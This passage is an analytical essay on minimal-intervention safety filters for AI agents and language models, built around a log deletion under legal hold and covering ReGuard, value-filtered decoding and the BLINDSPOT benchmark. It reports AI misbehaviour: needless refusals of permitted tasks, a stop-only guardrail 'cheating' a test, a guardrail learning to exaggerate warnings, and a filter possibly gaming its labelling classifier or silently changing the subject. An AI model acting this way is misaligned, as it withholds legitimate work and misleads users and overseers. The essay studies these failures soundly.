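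A defender can also argue that a wider licence to depart from commands invites abuse. Mill thought governments could abuse powers to prevent wrongdoing much more easily than powers to punish it, because almost any freedom can be described as making some offence easier. Similarly, almost any detour can be described as bad for the person who takes it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists ways an assistant can go wrong by favouring one party, including favouring the developer or society at the user's expense. A hospital that owns its wheelchairs might send patients past its pharmacy, or keep them from leaving until they have paid.

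The danger is real, but it is a much stronger objection to vague licences than to narrow ones. An instruction that the woman wrote herself, for one clinic on known dates, gives the hospital very little to exploit. Mill proposed that sellers of poisons record the time, buyer, quantity and stated purpose of each sale, so that honest customers could still buy them and misuse would leave evidence. A chair could similarly record every departure from a command, along with the aim the software inferred and the rule it applied, and the woman could show this record to someone outside the hospital. The least-change rule does not prevent abuse by itself either, since a hospital that wanted to keep patients in could put the exit in the failure set.

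## Applying the principle to written instructions and language models

An administrator types "Delete all logs older than 30 days" to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The command covers 1,000 logs, which are files that record what a computer system has done. A customer is suing the company, so it must keep 40 of those files as possible evidence, but the administrator doesn't know about this requirement, called a legal hold.

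The failure set is easy to state, because the agent must never delete a held file. It is much harder to say which permitted action is closest to her instruction, because there is no natural way to subtract sentences as a filter subtracts steering angles.

### Protecting the held files

Suppose the administrator wants to free disk space and keep her 300 recent logs. All the files are the same size. The oldest held file is 200 days old, and 150 logs are older than that. The agent could exclude the held files, change the date, ask her what to do, or refuse.

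| Response | Words changed | Old logs kept against her instruction | Share of the space freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "except those under legal hold" | 5 | 40 | 96% |
| Change "30" to "200" | 1 | 850 | 15% |
| Ask before deleting anything | 0 | 1,000 until she answers | None until she answers |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 | None |

If we count the words changed, the new date is a smaller change than the exclusion, although it leaves 21 times as many files in place. Asking and refusing get a perfect score on this measure because neither rewrites her instruction. If we count the files affected instead, the exclusion ranks first, and it also serves her purpose best.

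Changing "older" to "newer" also alters only one word, as the new date does, but the result is worse. The agent deletes the 300 recent logs, which are exactly the ones she wanted to keep, and keeps the 1,000 old ones. This edit still satisfies the legal constraint, because every held file is more than 30 days old. Small changes to a steering angle usually have small effects, except at places like junctions, but changing almost any word in a sentence could have a large effect.

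A designer could try to compare meanings instead of words. Embedding models turn a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure how far a filter has changed a chatbot's answer. It treats the lists for the original and filtered answers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. This is better than counting words because a paraphrase can score well. But an embedding model could easily rate the instructions to delete older logs and to delete newer logs as close, because they share a subject and differ by only one word.

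Counting files works here because the agent's action has a countable effect. Counting would be little help with "write to the customer and apologise". It also treats all files as equally important. If the administrator's real aim were to destroy the evidence, keeping 40 files would defeat her entire purpose. Keeping them would still be justified, because she has no right to destroy records that the other side in a lawsuit needs.

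The exclusion also depends on knowing which files are held. If the legal department keeps a list, the agent can delete the other 960 files and tell her which 40 it kept. If the hold covers "all records about the March outage", the agent has to judge which files those are and may not be able to undo a mistake, so it should ask her first. Unlike when a car is rolling towards a wall, there is usually time to ask before deleting old logs.

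### Learning what is unsafe

A designer needs equations for how a car moves and brakes to compute its safe set. There are no such equations for what happens after an agent deletes a file or sends a message. The consequences may depend on a lawsuit that is not recorded on the computer, or on what the recipient does next.

The problem is smaller when the model's words are converted into numbers. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes placing the usual least-change filter between the model and the machine. The filter can correct the model's chosen speed before the motors receive it. But it keeps the speed close to the model's choice, which may already be a poor match for what the person asked for.

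*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning the safe set from simulated outcomes, for agents that work entirely in text. It defines failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the words the agent produces. A small language model practises in a simulator and learns how close to failure each action will eventually lead and which action best avoids it. The trained model, ReGuard, acts as a last-resort filter for other agents, substituting its own action when it predicts a failure.

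In a driving simulation, the models read a description of the road and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard driving alone reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best general model in the comparison, GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 85.2% for a version of the guardrail that could read the simulator's state directly. Newer general models may well do better. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery failed.

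Pandya and colleagues also show why refusing isn't always safe. One guardrail in their tests could only stop the agent, and it had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation. They call this cheating, since a real car keeps moving when its software stops steering. Refusing to delete logs is much safer than refusing to steer, but it can still cause problems if the disk fills up.

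In the shopping test, the guardrail had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, while the untrained version of the guardrail's model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much. The test also measured only the total price, so a guardrail could pass by removing a child's medicine and keeping the chocolates. A guardrail that respected the shopper would need to know, or ask, which items she could most easily do without.

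In a third test, a simulated driver, played by another language model, chose the actions, and ReGuard gave advice when it predicted trouble. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so the test measured how well ReGuard communicated it. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capitals.

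A measure of deviation from the driver's commands would count this advice as no interference. But the training rewards any wording that keeps the driver safe, accurate or not. A guardrail trained this way could learn to exaggerate, and a driver who obeys an exaggerated warning is less able to judge for herself. Designers should check that the advice is true as well as effective.

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reliable simulator and a safety rule fixed in advance. Few companies have a simulator that models outcomes such as lawsuits. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes giving unsafe actions zero probability before the agent chooses, because a checker that inspects finished actions must cover every kind of violation in advance. But somebody still has to define the safe actions formally, which is hard without equations.

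### Changing the model's output as little as possible

Another approach measures distance between probabilities instead of sentences. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. A filter can change those probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much:

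$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\pi)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the model's usual probability for token $y$, and $q(y)$ is its probability after filtering. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the agent has written "To free up space, I will now", and the model's next word is "delete" with probability 0.5, "archive" with 0.3 or "list" with 0.2. A filter that rules out "delete" has to share that word's 0.5 between the other two.

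| | delete | archive | list | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Keep the ratio of the other two | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Make the other two equal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Always write "archive" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

The smallest change is to remove the forbidden word and scale up the rest in proportion. Its divergence is $\ln(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted words, here 0.5. If the model had been 99% likely to write "delete", $Z$ would be 0.01 and the divergence about 4.6. The change is therefore large when the filter forbids what the model was very likely to write, whatever the words mean. The divergence is infinite if the filter uses a word the model gave zero probability, so a filter that minimizes divergence can only choose words the model might have written anyway.

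Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, applies this rule at every token:

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q(y)=0\ \text{ if }\ V(y)<c$$

Here $V(y)$ is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model writes $y$ next and then continues as usual, and $c$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. This has the same form as the least-change formula for a car, but $V$ depends on what the unassisted model would probably do, while a car's safe set depends on what the best possible action could still achieve. It is as if a car's safe set depended on how the driver usually brakes.

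If $V$ is exact and there is always at least one permitted token, Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never makes a safe answer less likely, for any prompt. They also prove that after every token it writes, the filtered model has at least a probability $c$ of finishing safely. A third result limits needless interventions. If the usual model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the filter disturbs at most this share of its safe answers:

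$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, that is about 11%. Raising $c$ to 0.8 raises the limit to about 44%.

In practice nobody knows $V$, so a small network estimates it from the model's internal state. The safety proofs don't cover this estimate, so the method doesn't guarantee safety. It can still guarantee a limit on needless interventions, because the researchers set $c$ by checking the filter on a separate set of safe answers. They choose a target rate $\alpha$, and on average the filter disturbs no more than that share of new safe answers, provided they resemble those in the set.

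The table shows results on three standard sets of prompts, at the settings the researchers used to compare their method with a rival. They measured the values in the last column separately.

| Prompt set | Target rate α | Harmless answers, usual model | Harmless answers, filtered | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.45 | 84% | 93.5% | 44% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 76% | 93.5% | 12% |
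| BeaverTails | 0.65 | 86% | 92.5% | 31% |

The filter made answers considerably safer, but the settings in the table allow it to disturb between 45% and 85% of safe answers. Einbinder and colleagues advise against the 0.85 setting. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the filter left 83% of the HH-RLHF answers unchanged, but only 83% were harmless, no better than without the filter. A designer who wants few needless changes may therefore get almost no extra safety. Even so, the rival methods changed every answer, including the safe ones, because they adjust the probability of every token.

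Another language model classified the answers as harmless or harmful, and its labels matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 examples. The same model had labelled the filter's training data, so the filter may partly have learned to produce answers that this model would label harmless, whether or not they were. The filter also sometimes made answers worse. When asked about petrol bombs, the unfiltered model discussed their history, while the filtered one began to describe how to make them.

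Some filters for text also keep a buffer. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that earlier filters can keep text on the permitted side of a toxicity limit but let it come arbitrarily close to the limit. Their filter keeps the text a set distance from the limit, which leaves room for errors in the model of how the text develops. They tested it in simulations on a small language model.

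### Whether closeness to the model respects the user

A driver's filter stays close to what the driver did, whereas value-filtered decoding stays close to what the model would have written. The user's request enters the formula only as part of the model's input. In the three-word example, the administrator asked for deletion, and the filter favoured "archive" over "list" because the model gave "archive" a higher probability. It would have done so even if she had said she hated archives, provided the model still gave "archive" the higher probability.

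There is still a reasonable case for keeping close to the model's usual answer. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so that answer is normally a fair attempt at what the user asked for, and a filter that leaves it alone preserves that help. She may also have picked this model because she likes how it answers. And the filter doesn't have to guess what she wants.

But a filter that stays close to the model's output follows the user's instructions only as well as the model does. If a user asks for a reply in Welsh and the model tends to drift into English, the filter will preserve the drift and count a return to Welsh as a deviation. The developer's training produced the model's habits, so the filter preserves the developer's choices, and the user's only where the two agree.

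Measurements by Einbinder and colleagues suggest that changing a model's answers less does not necessarily mean doing more of what the user asked. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their filter kept answers much closer to the usual model's than its rivals did, but it was no better at combining safety with helpfulness, which the researchers defined as doing what the user had asked.

One of their examples shows how a small change in wording can lead to a different answer. A user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. Both the usual model and the filtered one begin by saying that they don't endorse illegal activities but can provide some help. The usual model continues with "advice" and starts to explain how to plan a theft. The filtered one continues with the near-synonym "tips" and goes on to discuss appraising and collecting jewellery. Like other stepwise filters, this one doesn't measure how far the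 whole answer will end up from the original.

The user isn't entitled to help with a theft, so withholding it doesn't wrong her. But the answer changes the subject while appearing to reply to her question. Given how the answer began, a plain refusal would probably have changed the model's output more, but it would have told her what she wasn't getting. Some developers already call for that openness in their published rules. The KL divergence is a sensible way to stop a filter from changing good answers, but judging whether the result respects the user requires comparing it with her request.

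### Choosing among graded responses

An agent can also respond to a risky instruction without rewriting anything. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, a test of how agents handle long tasks, list responses that range from allowing a request to blocking it. Applied to the logs, they look roughly like this:

| Response | What the agent does with the logs |
|---|---|
| Allow | Deletes all 1,000 |
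| Warn | Deletes all 1,000 and mentions the hold |
| Inspect the policy | Looks up the rules on legal holds, then decides |
| Restrict the scope | Deletes the 960 that are not held |
| Ask for clarification | Asks the administrator what she wants done with the held files |
| Request approval | Waits for valid permission, here from the legal department |
| Block | Deletes nothing |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to someone with more authority |

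They also include rolling back, which here would mean restoring the files from a backup, if there is one. Their rule is to choose the response with the lowest cost that still prevents the harm. This is the least-change rule with cost in place of distance, so it doesn't require comparing sentences. Allowing the request would not protect the held files, and neither would a warning that arrives with the deletion. Restricting the scope, asking, requesting approval and blocking can all protect them, so the choice among these depends only on their costs.

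But Asif and colleagues leave the cost of each response blank in their template, give no method for setting it, and report no results for the rule. The order in the table is therefore not an established ranking, and it is open to Dawson's objection to the public health ladder.

The study tested whether 13 models complete permitted tasks and refuse forbidden ones. A simulated user talked to each agent for an average of 14.7 turns, in settings such as finance and file sharing, and often tried to lead it gradually into breaking a rule. Many scenarios had both a forbidden version and a permitted one. In one pair, the user asks the agent to send a confidential report either to an outsider without approval or to an authorized colleague, so an agent that refuses both requests has misapplied the rule.

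In the preliminary results, models that refused more permitted tasks weren't necessarily safer. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out forbidden actions in 4% of hostile conversations and needlessly refused 17% of permitted tasks. The corresponding rates were 2% and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 58% and 33% for Mistral Large 3. These figures call for some caution, because the shares of permitted tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed and refused add up to 107%, although by the paper's own definitions they can't exceed 100%.

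One of their findings also bears on how to measure an agent's departure from an instruction. A judge that saw only the agent's final message agreed with the full assessment in 71% of cases and missed 22% of the forbidden actions. An agent can write a cautious message after it has already sent a file, so the effects of its actions, such as which files are gone, are better evidence than what it writes.

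Someone therefore still has to decide how much weight to give questions and mistakes, and fixed weights won't work. Suppose a question takes the administrator two minutes, and losing a piece of evidence is as bad as 1,000 minutes of wasted work. If the agent is 99% sure that its list of held files is complete, deleting the other 960 has an expected loss of 10 minutes, so it should ask. At 99.9%, the expected loss falls to one minute, so it should go ahead. Each question also does more harm when there are many, because of alarm fatigue.

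The administrator can judge how much she minds being interrupted, but she shouldn't decide how much losing evidence matters. When a machine refuses a command on legal grounds, Slavkovik and colleagues want a structured exchange in which it states the rule and the reason for it before the user overrules the refusal. Here, losing the evidence would harm the other side in the lawsuit, so if she objects to the hold, the agent should send her to the legal department and keep the 40 files in the meantime.
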